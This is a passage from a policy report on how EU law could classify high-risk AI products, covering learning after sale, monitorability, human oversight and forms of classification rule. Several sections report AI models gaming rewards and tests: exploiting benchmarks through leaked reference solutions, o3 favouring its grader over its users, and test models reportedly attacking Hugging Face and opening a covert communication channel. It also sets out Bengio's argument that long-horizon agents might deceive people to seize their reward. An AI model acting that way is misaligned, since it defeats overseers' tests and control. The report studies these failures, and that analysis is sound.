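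Rates of exploitation can also change abruptly from one version of a model to the next. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 3,810 runs that had passed coding and other agent tests. On one coding benchmark, the share of tasks that a model had passed at least once by deliberate exploitation, often by finding the reference solution in the project's history, was 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 11 per cent for the newer Fable 5.1 and zero for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The researchers did not standardise the test conditions, so part of the change may come from differences in what the models could access. Still, it seems unlikely that both companies gave up reinforcement learning between versions, so how developers use the method probably matters more than whether they use it.

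A model that rarely cheats in one test may still cheat often in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text-based games with deliberate loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in others. None of these studies measured how often a robot or a medical device exploits its reward, but they do show that the problem persists in some of the most carefully tested AI systems.

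### Agents that plan far ahead

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, want lawmakers to go beyond classification and forbid developers to build agents that are trained to maximise their reward and can plan much further ahead than people. They argue that any agent trained this way has a reason to stop people from withholding its reward. A weak agent can do nothing about it, but one that plans that far ahead might deceive people or take control of whatever delivers the reward. Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, because testers would have to find out whether it would escape control without giving it the chance to do so, as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI explains in its summary of the article (2024).

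A blog post, *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), argues that some arguments about AI risk misdescribe reinforcement learning. It says that a reward only makes the action that led to it more likely, and that the system need not value or seek the reward, just as it need not value a change in its parameters. This is a fair account of simple systems, but there is some evidence that training can produce a model that pursues high scores. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which o3 had to choose between what its human users wanted and what its grader would reward. It favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

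The worry about testing also became less theoretical in 2026. In July, OpenAI models under test launched cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the tests. According to Rogero, models had by then been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months, and the company noticed only when the system crashed. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

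The argument of Bengio and colleagues has little bearing on a warehouse robot that plans only as far as its next delivery. It concerns agents that plan over long periods, whether or not they were trained by reinforcement learning. The criterion is therefore a capability, and the training method matters only as one way of producing it. A high-risk class would be the wrong instrument for these agents, because a conformity assessment is of little use if tests cannot reveal the danger.

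### What a certificate covers when a product keeps learning

A notified body's certificate is based on the design or specimen it examined, but a product that learns after sale changes from what was examined, and each copy changes differently. If 10,000 cleaning robots each adjusted their model every night, they would create 3.65 million versions in a year. There would not be time to run even the 3,000 failure-free trials needed to show that a version's failure rate is below one in 1,000, because each version would be replaced the next night.

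An ordinary software update also replaces the version that an assessor examined, but the manufacturer can test the new version before releasing it. The same is true when a company collects data from its customers and retrains the model centrally. When the model learns inside the product, changes take effect without this test unless the manufacturer builds in a check that each one must pass.

Early test results may be a poor guide to how a system will behave after further learning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) followed models while they trained on a flawed reward. Some versions exploited the flaw in fewer than 5 per cent of cases but scored high on a separate measure of how far they had internalised the flawed reward. After a little more training, such versions exploited it in 37 per cent of cases. Versions that had started at 15 to 30 per cent but scored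 low on the measure reached 25 per cent, so an assessor who looked only at early behaviour would have favoured the versions that later exploited the flaw more often.

Learning in use also creates feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a forklift might warn its driver of people nearby and treat every dismissed warning as a false alarm. Busy drivers dismiss some genuine warnings too, so the forklift learns to give fewer. Once it stops warning in a given situation, the driver has nothing to respond to, so the forklift collects no further evidence that a warning was needed and logs fewer false alarms.

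Rogero recounts that OpenAI found a harmless loop of this kind in its own training in 2026. A reward meant to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company used some of those answers to train further models, and several versions mentioned goblins far too often. Users could easily notice this, but a forklift's slightly late warnings might go unnoticed for months.

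Gilbert and colleagues use a thermostat to separate three kinds of feedback. An ordinary thermostat reacts to the temperature by a fixed rule, without learning. A smart thermostat may also adjust the rule based on how well it worked. Using a thermostat may also change the household, for example by changing what temperature people find comfortable. This effect, which the researchers call exo-feedback, can occur even if the thermostat never learns.

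A frozen model can still become less accurate. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) mentions a system for predicting acute kidney injury that became less accurate as patterns of disease changed. This is distribution shift over time, and a model that kept learning might have stayed more accurate. A rule that pushed manufacturers to freeze every model would avoid the risk of harmful changes after sale but increase the risk of models becoming outdated.

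### What a safety case would have to show

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline a safety case for these systems, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. It rests on four claims:

1. The system is safe in its current configuration.
2. When it changes its behaviour in response to a reward or penalty, the change introduces no new hazard.
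3. If it cannot make a safe change, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
4. It is safe once it is in that state.

Bragg and Habli write about systems that learn while they operate, and most of the difficulty in their argument comes from the claim about changes. If the developers freeze the policy before sale, the argument no longer needs that claim, and the rest looks much like the case for any other control system. Their outline shows that learning after sale is much harder to justify than reinforcement learning itself.

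Bragg and Habli identify seven open problems, several of which any manufacturer would face if it wanted its product to keep learning. Monitoring has to detect warning signs before an accident, and somebody has to know what those signs are. Strict limits on learning make a system easier to analyse, but may stop it from discovering the safest action. Switching to a fail-safe state can itself be dangerous. For example, a car that hands control back to its driver at high speed may be less safe than one that slows down first. They also ask whether a learning system should be allowed to update its own safety case, an idea they call highly contentious. An assessor would have good reason to refuse, because a flaw in the system's learning could then also corrupt the evidence for its safety.

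Some engineering measures make the claim about changes easier to support. *From Sensor-Empowered Ubiquitous Computing to Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, recommends recording a robot's successive states so that engineers can audit its changes and restore an earlier version. A manufacturer can also fix the limits within which learning takes place. For example, a smart thermostat could learn any schedule if a separate, conventional controller kept the boiler from overheating.

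### How EU law treats learning after sale

The EU's laws on AI, consumer products and liability all take learning after sale into account, but none makes it a criterion for classifying a product as high-risk.

If a high-risk AI system continues to learn, Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires its provider to develop it in a way that eliminates or reduces, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. The provider must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk for some other reason, so continued learning does not by itself make a system high-risk. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so a frozen model can also be an AI system.

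The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024 and covers consumer products to the extent that no more specific EU safety law does. Article 6 lists what to consider when judging whether a product is safe, including its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where the nature of the product requires it. If no more specific law covered a toy robot that learns, its manufacturer would have to consider what the robot might learn. The Regulation does not require a notified body to assess the robot because it learns.

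The 2024 Product Liability Directive determines when a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features after sale. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if the defect came from software still within the manufacturer's control.

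Liability gives manufacturers a financial reason to limit what their products can learn, without anyone having to define a class of learning products. But it applies after somebody has been hurt, and the injured person generally still has to prove that the product was defective. For a product that could kill, lawmakers may reasonably want an independent check before sale as well. EU machinery law provides one for certain machines, identified by their "self-evolving behaviour".

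### Whether either property should decide the class

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett names reinforcement learning as one technical approach that lawmakers could use to define what a rule covers. This criterion is attractive because designers can omit a penalty from the reward without noticing, the harm may emerge only over a long sequence of actions, and the comparison of the DeepSeek models suggests that heavy use of reinforcement learning increases cheating.

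Classifying every AI system trained by reinforcement learning as high-risk would include far too much. Thaman notes that agents built on language models typically undergo some reinforcement learning, so the class would cover a chatbot that suggests recipes. It would also put Claude Opus 4.5, which had no exploits on standard tasks, in the same class as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had an exploit rate of 13.9 per cent.

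The test would also miss dangerous systems. Supervised models, too, can learn shortcuts that score well on their developers' measure of success. Rogero cites a pneumonia detection model that learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Such shortcuts can make any learned model unpredictable. Manufacturers could also avoid the high-risk label without making their products safer, by training one policy with reinforcement learning and then using supervised learning to train a second model to copy it. The product would contain only the copy, which would behave in much the same way.

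If developers freeze a policy before sale, assessors can test it like any other model, except that they should let it run through whole tasks, first in simulation and then under supervision in the real world. The policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so a small early mistake can lead it into conditions that a set of recorded examples does not contain. A supervised model that steers a car needs the same testing, as does any system that acts repeatedly without a person approving each step, however its developers trained it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes a similar criterion.

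There is a stronger case for classifying a system as high-risk because it learns after sale than because it was trained by trial and error. Learning after sale changes the product after it was tested, which undermines the evidence behind its certificate. But learning after sale would be a poor test by itself, because it would miss a surgical robot controlled by a model that no longer learns. For products that do learn, the risk depends largely on what they can change. Learning how close a robot arm may move to a person is riskier than learning a new map of a living room. Regulators can also accept some changes in advance, as they do for medical software with approved change plans.

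Learning after sale is a good reason for stricter duties when three conditions hold: the learning can alter a function whose failure could seriously injure someone, no fixed limit or independent protection contains the result, and nobody tests the changes before they take effect. A manufacturer can avoid these duties by testing each change or adding a conventional controller to contain the result, and either step makes the product safer. Reinforcement learning justifies a narrower requirement. If a system in a dangerous product learned by reward, the manufacturer should show the assessor what the reward was, what it left out, and how the system behaved over complete tasks when the easiest way to score well was harmful.

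## Judging whether failures can be noticed and stopped in time

Unpredictable behaviour and learning after sale matter less if somebody notices a failure and stops it before it hurts anyone. Monitorability is the degree to which people or other devices can do this, and it depends on the whole product rather than the model alone. If a voice-controlled lamp mishears its owner, the light stays off and the owner tries again. If the same speech recognition is used to take down a prescription and hears "fifty" for "fifteen", the wrong dose may reach the patient before anybody checks it.

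### Four questions about a failure

An assessor can break monitorability into four questions:

1. Is the failure visible in the output? A robot that drops a box has obviously failed, but a scan report that misses a tumour looks like a report on a healthy patient.
2. Does someone or something watch for it? An obvious failure in an empty warehouse at night can go on until morning.
3. Is there time to act? The time between the first sign and the harm has to cover noticing, deciding and bringing the product to a safe state.
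4. Can the harm be undone? A shop can replace a scratched table, but a surgeon cannot always repair a crushed hand.

Protection fails if the answer to any of the first three questions is no. Suppose nine failures in ten are visible, somebody is watching for nine in ten of those, and nine in ten of the failures they see leave enough time to act. People then stop 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of all failures. The other 27 per cent matter less if the harm can be undone. Under the AI Act, the Commission also considers whether harm can be undone when it adds to the list of high-risk uses. Car engineers ask a related question when they rate how well a driver could control a failure.

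Whether people can notice and stop a failure in time can depend on whether it occurs in a single output or across a long series of them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight from oversight of the system as a whole. A radiologist can correct one faulty report as it appears, but only someone who compares results over weeks can see a slow decline in the model's accuracy. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

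### What makes failures harder to catch

Failures are harder to notice when a system's reasoning is opaque. A supervisor who cannot see why a system recommended a dose can judge only the dose itself, which may not look wrong even when it is. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes the further concern that busy clinicians may rely too heavily on a system whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Faster systems also leave people less time to stop a failure.

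The more autonomously a system runs, the less often a person is watching it. If a system needs approval for every step, a person can at least check each one. Pan and colleagues studied 86 AI agent systems in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of these systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that people were the main check on quality in 74 per cent.

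When a system is widely used, the people monitoring it can have too much to handle. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent remote staff more requests than they could answer. How much checking a system needs can also be hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Wide use also makes harm harder to undo, since a fault in 10,000 products may injure several people before the manufacturer receives the first complaint.

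### Half a second to stop a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm and a person are 0.8 m apart and the gap closes at 1.6 m/s. They will meet in 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 seconds. In that time, a supervisor would have to see the movement, recognise that it is wrong and press the stop button, and the arm would have to come to rest.

Research on partly automated cars gives an idea of how long people need to intervene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Zhang and colleagues analysed 520 cases and found an average of 2.72 seconds. The fastest average in any study was 0.69 seconds. Reports from four vehicle manufacturers gave an average of 1.14 seconds. The gap between the arm and the person would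 close by 1.8 m in 1.14 seconds and by 4.4 m in 2.72 seconds.

Supervising a robot is a different job from driving, but these figures probably understate the time a supervisor would need, because the car told its driver when to act. Some people also need much longer than the average. Slowing the arm to a closing speed of 0.25 m/s would leave 3.2 seconds, which is enough for an average driver but not for everyone. According to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, driving standards specify only "sufficient warning time", without giving a number.

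At 1.6 m/s, even an alert supervisor cannot stop the arm in time, but an automatic stop might. If a laser scanner detects the person and triggers the stop within 0.1 seconds, and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to come to rest, the gap closes by at most 0.64 m. The remaining 0.16 m is small enough that the assessor should ask for stopping times measured with the heaviest load.

### Ten thousand false alarms

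A monitor that alerts a person can fail for a different reason. Suppose one event in 10,000 is hazardous, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe cases. A million events include 100 hazards, of which it catches 95. The other 999,900 events are safe and produce 9,999 false alarms. If *h* is the share of events that are hazardous, *s* the share of hazards caught and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is:

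*sh* / (*sh* + *f*(1 − *h*)) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Only about one alarm in 106 is genuine. If each takes a minute to check, the person monitoring them spends 168 hours finding 95 hazards. Dismissing every alarm unread would be correct 99 per cent of the time, so the person learns to ignore the monitor. If they dismissed half of the alarms at random, they and the monitor would together catch about 48 hazards in 100, rather than the 95 given in the monitor's specification. The monitor raises no alarm for the other five, and a person who relies on it may have stopped looking for them.

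*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises human factors research showing that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and as they spend longer watching. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians dismiss alerts from systems they do not trust.

The table shows what would help.

| Monitor | Hazards caught per million events | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
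|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches every hazard | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False alarms in 0.01% of safe cases | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Two monitors that must agree, with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Improving a monitor so that it catches every hazard makes almost no difference to the person watching, because most alarms would still be false. The false alarm rate has to fall a hundredfold before half of the alarms are genuine. Requiring two monitors to agree achieves nearly the same result, but only if they rarely make the same mistakes, and it misses five more hazards.

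### How well people supervise automation

People supervising an AI system catch some of its failures, but much depends on how obvious the failure is. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 experienced drivers in a simulator. Each faced six silent failures, in which the car overlooked a hazard and gave no warning. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least eight seconds, and the drivers had practised on a similar failure beforehand. They still failed to take over in 14.5 per cent of trials, and did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first.

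Supervisors are also poor judges of their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault was silent, meaning that the automatic checks still passed, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), a driving study with 24 people, found that slower reactions to a silent failure went with a stronger feeling of control. The driving researchers call their results preliminary, but both studies suggest that an assessor should not accept users' confidence as evidence of good supervision.

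Vigilance may fade quickly after a visible failure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. In a simulated ward, 38 doctors stopped 83 per cent of unsafe drug recommendations, or 92 per cent counting requests for senior help. But the unsafe doses were extreme, a third of all recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors were under no time pressure. They also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. At these rates, if only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, doctors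 would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. Stopping safe recommendations may do little harm if the doctor's own choice is good, but it would remove much of the system's benefit.

Subtler errors are more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

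Training does not remove the risk that people will follow wrong advice from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. Those who could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9 per cent, and those whose advice was wrong in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

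Over-reliance is not universal. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. Errors in these experiments were far more common than they should be in a product fit for sale. People are worse at detecting rare signals, so supervision could be less effective in practice than in the laboratory.

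### Runtime monitors and explanations

A runtime monitor is a device or program that checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm or intervenes when a check fails. It can check the system's inputs, as out-of-distribution detection does, or its outputs, for example by blocking any command above a fixed speed. It can also measure the hazard directly, as the laser scanner beside the robot arm does when it measures how close a person is. The scanner works the same way whether the arm moved because of a shortcut, a bad reward or a loose cable.

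Monitors help most when they fail in different cases from the system or person they check. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if a person catches 80 per cent of hazards and an AI monitor catches 60 per cent, only 8 per cent get past both (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). This assumes that their errors are independent. If the monitor misses everything the person misses, 20 per cent still get past both. A second model trained on the same data, or a backup scanner that can be obscured by the same dust as the first, may add much less protection than its test results suggest.

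A monitor that passes faulty work can also mislead. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. The participants readily found faults in work that failed the checks, but missed most of the faults in work that passed.

Explanation methods are meant to show people why a model produced an output, such as by highlighting the part of a scan that influenced it most. They have a weak record of helping people supervise AI systems. In the intensive care study, the half of the doctors who wore working eye trackers spent no more time looking at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

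Wang and colleagues tested something similar in cars. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a missing box could show that the car had failed to detect a pedestrian. This display improved drivers' awareness of the situation, and better awareness was associated with more successful takeovers. Showing the car's planned path mainly increased trust, even though the car was about to fail. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate one.

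### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows no amendments to the article as of 27 July 2026.

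As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

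A provider could install the stop button and the robot arm would still be dangerous, because nobody could press the button in time. Article 14 should not excuse this, because it requires oversight to be effective and presents it as a remedy especially for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. The duty to make people aware of automation bias looks weak given the trial of AI-trained doctors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the provider has to enable this awareness, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where staffing and time pressure also matter. They want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

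Article 14 applies only to systems already classified as high-risk, so it does not determine which systems are. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a design that encourages over-reliance is not a criterion for that classification either.

### Classifying by inputs and outputs

In *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation*, Grieman and Early (2023) propose a classification that depends much more on human understanding. They ask whether people understand the system's inputs and how it should use them, and whether people can foresee its effects. The answers give four categories, shown here with their examples.

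| | Foreseeable effects | Unforeseeable effects |
|---|---|---|
| Well-understood inputs | Music generator | Weeding system, which may remove plants the soil needs |
| Poorly understood inputs | Video recommendations | Self-driving car |

The self-driving car's category calls for the most scrutiny and the music generator's for the least. Explainability helps experts who understand the inputs, as radiologists understand X-rays, check whether the model relies on the right features. Even when experts don't understand the inputs, explanations may expose an unreasonable rule. Explanations can also help investigators find the cause of an accident.

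The grid measures uncertainty better than it measures harm. An X-ray reader has well-understood inputs and foreseeable errors, so it falls beside the music generator on the grid, although a missed cancer can kill. Grieman and Early recognise that foreseeable harm can be serious, and suggest that the manufacturer of a robot hairdresser that might stab its customers should perhaps be liable for every injury. A lawmaker who adopted the grid would still need to add a measure of severity.

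### Whether opacity alone justifies stricter duties

On one view, opacity alone justifies stricter duties, because a model can pass its tests by relying on a shortcut, as Grieman and Early also warn. The weak record of explanations in experiments does not defeat this argument, because those experiments tested people who had to judge each output as it appeared, whereas an assessor can study a model for weeks before sale.

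The opposing view is that a well-tested opaque device with an independent safety stop is safer than an explainable device without one. Suppose an opaque robot arm makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and its stop fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, a dangerous movement goes unstopped once in a million hours. An explainable arm that makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours but has no stop would have unstopped movements 100 times as often, and knowing why it moved would not protect a person standing next to it.

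The second view is stronger for machines like the arm, but it holds only if a sensor can detect the danger without relying on the model and stopping is safe. Many products do not meet these conditions. No scanner can detect that a diagnostic system has overlooked a tumour, and switching off a ventilator may kill the patient. In diagnosis, a doctor's judgement is often the last protection, and opacity removes some of the evidence the doctor needs. Opacity is therefore a good reason for stricter duties when only human judgement can prevent a failure from doing serious harm.

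An assessor should therefore ask for different evidence in each case. For the arm, the assessor needs the measured stopping distance and proof that the scanner still works when the arm's own sensors fail. For the diagnostic system, the evidence should come from a trial measuring how many errors doctors catch when they work under normal time pressure and the system occasionally gives plausible but wrong outputs.

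## Choosing the form of the rule

A classification rule has to sort thousands of products before anyone assesses them in detail, using facts the manufacturer already has. An assessor can spend weeks finding out whether a single robot arm behaves predictably and whether anyone could stop it in time. Lawmakers therefore need a proxy for the danger that is easier to observe, such as the product's purpose or how its developers trained it.

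### Six forms of rule

Schuett lists six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do. It should be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, usable with the information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. The list omits resistance to evasion, which matters a great deal when providers classify their own products and pay the costs of a high-risk classification.

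The ratings in this table are rough, and careful drafting can improve on most of them.

| Form | Example | Legal certainty | Ease of checking | Resistance to evasion | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of products or uses | AI that screens job applicants | High in typical cases, low at the edges | Easy, from manuals and marketing | Moderate, since providers word the purpose | Moderately fast, as new uses appear |
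| Technical property | Reinforcement learning | High if well defined | Easy for the developer, harder for outsiders | Low, since developers can switch technique | Fast |
| Combination | A listed use and a listed technique | Fairly high | Requires two checks | Low if both are required, higher if either is enough | As fast as its less durable part |
| Weighed criteria | Severity, autonomy and reversibility together | Low | Slow | High if an authority does the weighing | Slowly |
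| Case-by-case risk assessment | The provider estimates the risk of its own product | Low | Hard | Low if the provider does it | Slowly |
| Numerical threshold | An amount of computation used in training | Very high | Easy for the developer | Low, since developers can stay just below | Very fast |

Even a list of uses leaves some cases unclear. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a 2023 appliedAI Initiative study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI uses. The AI Act, for example, lists some uses in education and vocational training, but it is unclear whether these include an AI agent that trains a company's own staff.

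A numerical threshold removes most of this doubt, but it measures something only loosely related to harm. The AI Act sets one for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train such a model, the Act presumes that it has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties for systemic risk. This class is separate from the high-risk class. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that risk also depends on the model's design, the quality of its training and its use, and that smaller models can be just as risky. Ebers adds that France and Germany lobbied successfully to keep two of their start-ups below the threshold.

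Thresholds for training computation also become outdated quickly. If developers needed half as much computation each year to reach the same capability, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original value after three years to keep covering equally capable models. The Commission can amend the threshold, but it would not be much use for ordinary products, because a small model that controls a saw may need very little computation to train.

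### Naming the source of the risk

Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers. Most definitions include game-playing programs that need no regulation. A definition that required a system to achieve its goals would exclude a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Lawmakers should instead name the source of the risk they want to reduce, which may be the technique used to build a system, its application, or its capabilities.

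In Schuett's assessment, which the paper acknowledges is subjective, rules based on techniques, applications or capabilities are all precise, understandable and practical. Only rules based on applications avoid covering too much. A rule based on techniques could cover harmless game-playing agents because some of them use reinforcement learning, and a rule based on capabilities could cover a vending machine because it can move physical objects, as an industrial robot can. Rules based on capabilities should stay relevant longest, because nobody knows which of today's techniques developers will still be using. But none of the three, used alone, covers every system that needs regulation.

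Schuett recommends combining criteria, for example in a law that covers facial recognition systems that are used for police work and built with supervised learning. This makes the rule narrower and more precise, but each added condition is another way for a dangerous system to fall outside it. Developers know which technique they used, but the technique may be a poor guide to how the product behaves. For example, supervised learning can be used to copy a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning.

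The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act combined a list of techniques with a list of high-risk uses. The final Act drops the list of techniques and defines AI broadly enough to include systems based on logic or stored knowledge.

### An invented example with 1,000 products

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI products are hazardous. A use-based rule flags 85 of these and 90 harmless products, while a property-based rule flags 60 hazardous products and 240 harmless ones. Let *c* be the cost of assessing one product and *m* the average cost of missing a hazardous one, including those that never hurt anyone. Assume for now that an assessment always removes the hazard.

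| Rule | Hazardous products flagged | Harmless products flagged | Hazardous products missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 85 | 90 | 15 | 175*c* + 15*m* |
| Property | 60 | 240 | 40 | 300*c* + 40*m* |
| Both required | 50 | 20 | 50 | 70*c* + 50*m* |
| Either is enough | 95 | 310 | 5 | 405*c* + 5*m* |
| Assess everything | 100 | 900 | 0 | 1,000*c* |

The property rule alone is worse than the use rule on both counts. It misses more hazardous products and flags more harmless ones, so it costs more whatever the values of *c* and *m*. The choice between the other rules depends on how expensive a missed hazard is:

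- The use rule beats requiring both when 175*c* + 15*m* < 70*c* + 50*m*, which means *m* > 3*c*.
- Accepting either beats the use rule when 405*c* + 5*m* < 175*c* + 15*m*, which means *m* > 23*c*.
- Assessing everything beats accepting either when 1,000*c* < 405*c* + 5*m*, which means *m* > 119*c*.

The use rule identifies 35 more hazardous products than the "both" rule but requires 105 more assessments, or three per additional product. Adding the property test as an alternative identifies only 10 more and requires another 230 assessments, or 23 per additional product. If an assessment costs €20,000, the use rule is therefore the cheapest of the three when a missed hazard costs between €60,000 and €460,000. These limits would double if assessments removed only half of the hazards they should.

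Real figures would differ, and a better-chosen property could do much better than this one. But the example shows that a test that performs poorly on its own can still be useful alongside another if the harm is serious enough. Lawmakers could reasonably require a product to meet both tests to count as high-risk if its failures would do little harm, but only one of them if it could kill.

### The White Paper's test of sector and use

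The European Commission's 2020 White Paper proposed a rule with two conditions that both concerned use, rather than one concerning use and the other technique. An AI application would be high-risk only if it belonged to a high-risk sector and its use there was likely to involve significant risks. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2 of 4)*, the law would list the sectors "specifically and exhaustively", with healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as likely candidates. A use might count as risky if it could cause injury, death or significant damage, or if it had legal effects on a person's rights.

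The sector test is easy to apply, and the use test keeps harmless applications out of the class. A hospital's appointment system belongs to healthcare, but a fault in it will not usually injure anyone. However, a dangerous product in an unlisted sector would not be classified as high-risk. The Commission proposed exceptions to address part of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Proposes Risk-Based Framework for Potential AI Regulations* (2020) explains that AI used in employment or for remote biometric identification would always count as high-risk. These exceptions would not have covered a dangerous household robot if lawmakers had left consumer goods off the list.

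Critics disagreed about how clear the test was. The think tank cep objected that it gave too little legal certainty, because the Commission had not explained when a risk was "significant". The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* found the test clear, but warned that it might be too simple for some complex uses. Both can be right, because the test combined a clear list of sectors with an unclear term, "significant". The AI Act partly answers cep's objection by naming particular uses within each listed area, so a provider can usually compare its product with a description.

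### Criteria for extending the list

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use if it falls within one of these areas and poses at least as great a risk as the systems already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission has to consider eleven criteria, which are listed on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* page.

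| Article 7(2) | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) | The intended purpose |
| (b) | How widely people use the system or are likely to use it |
| (c) | The kind and amount of data it processes, especially sensitive personal data |
| (d) | How autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override a harmful decision |
| (e) | Harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about such harm |
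| (f) | How severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect |
| (g) | Whether people depend on the outcome and cannot reasonably opt out |
| (h) | Whether those affected are vulnerable or have less power than the organisation using it |
| (i) | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome |
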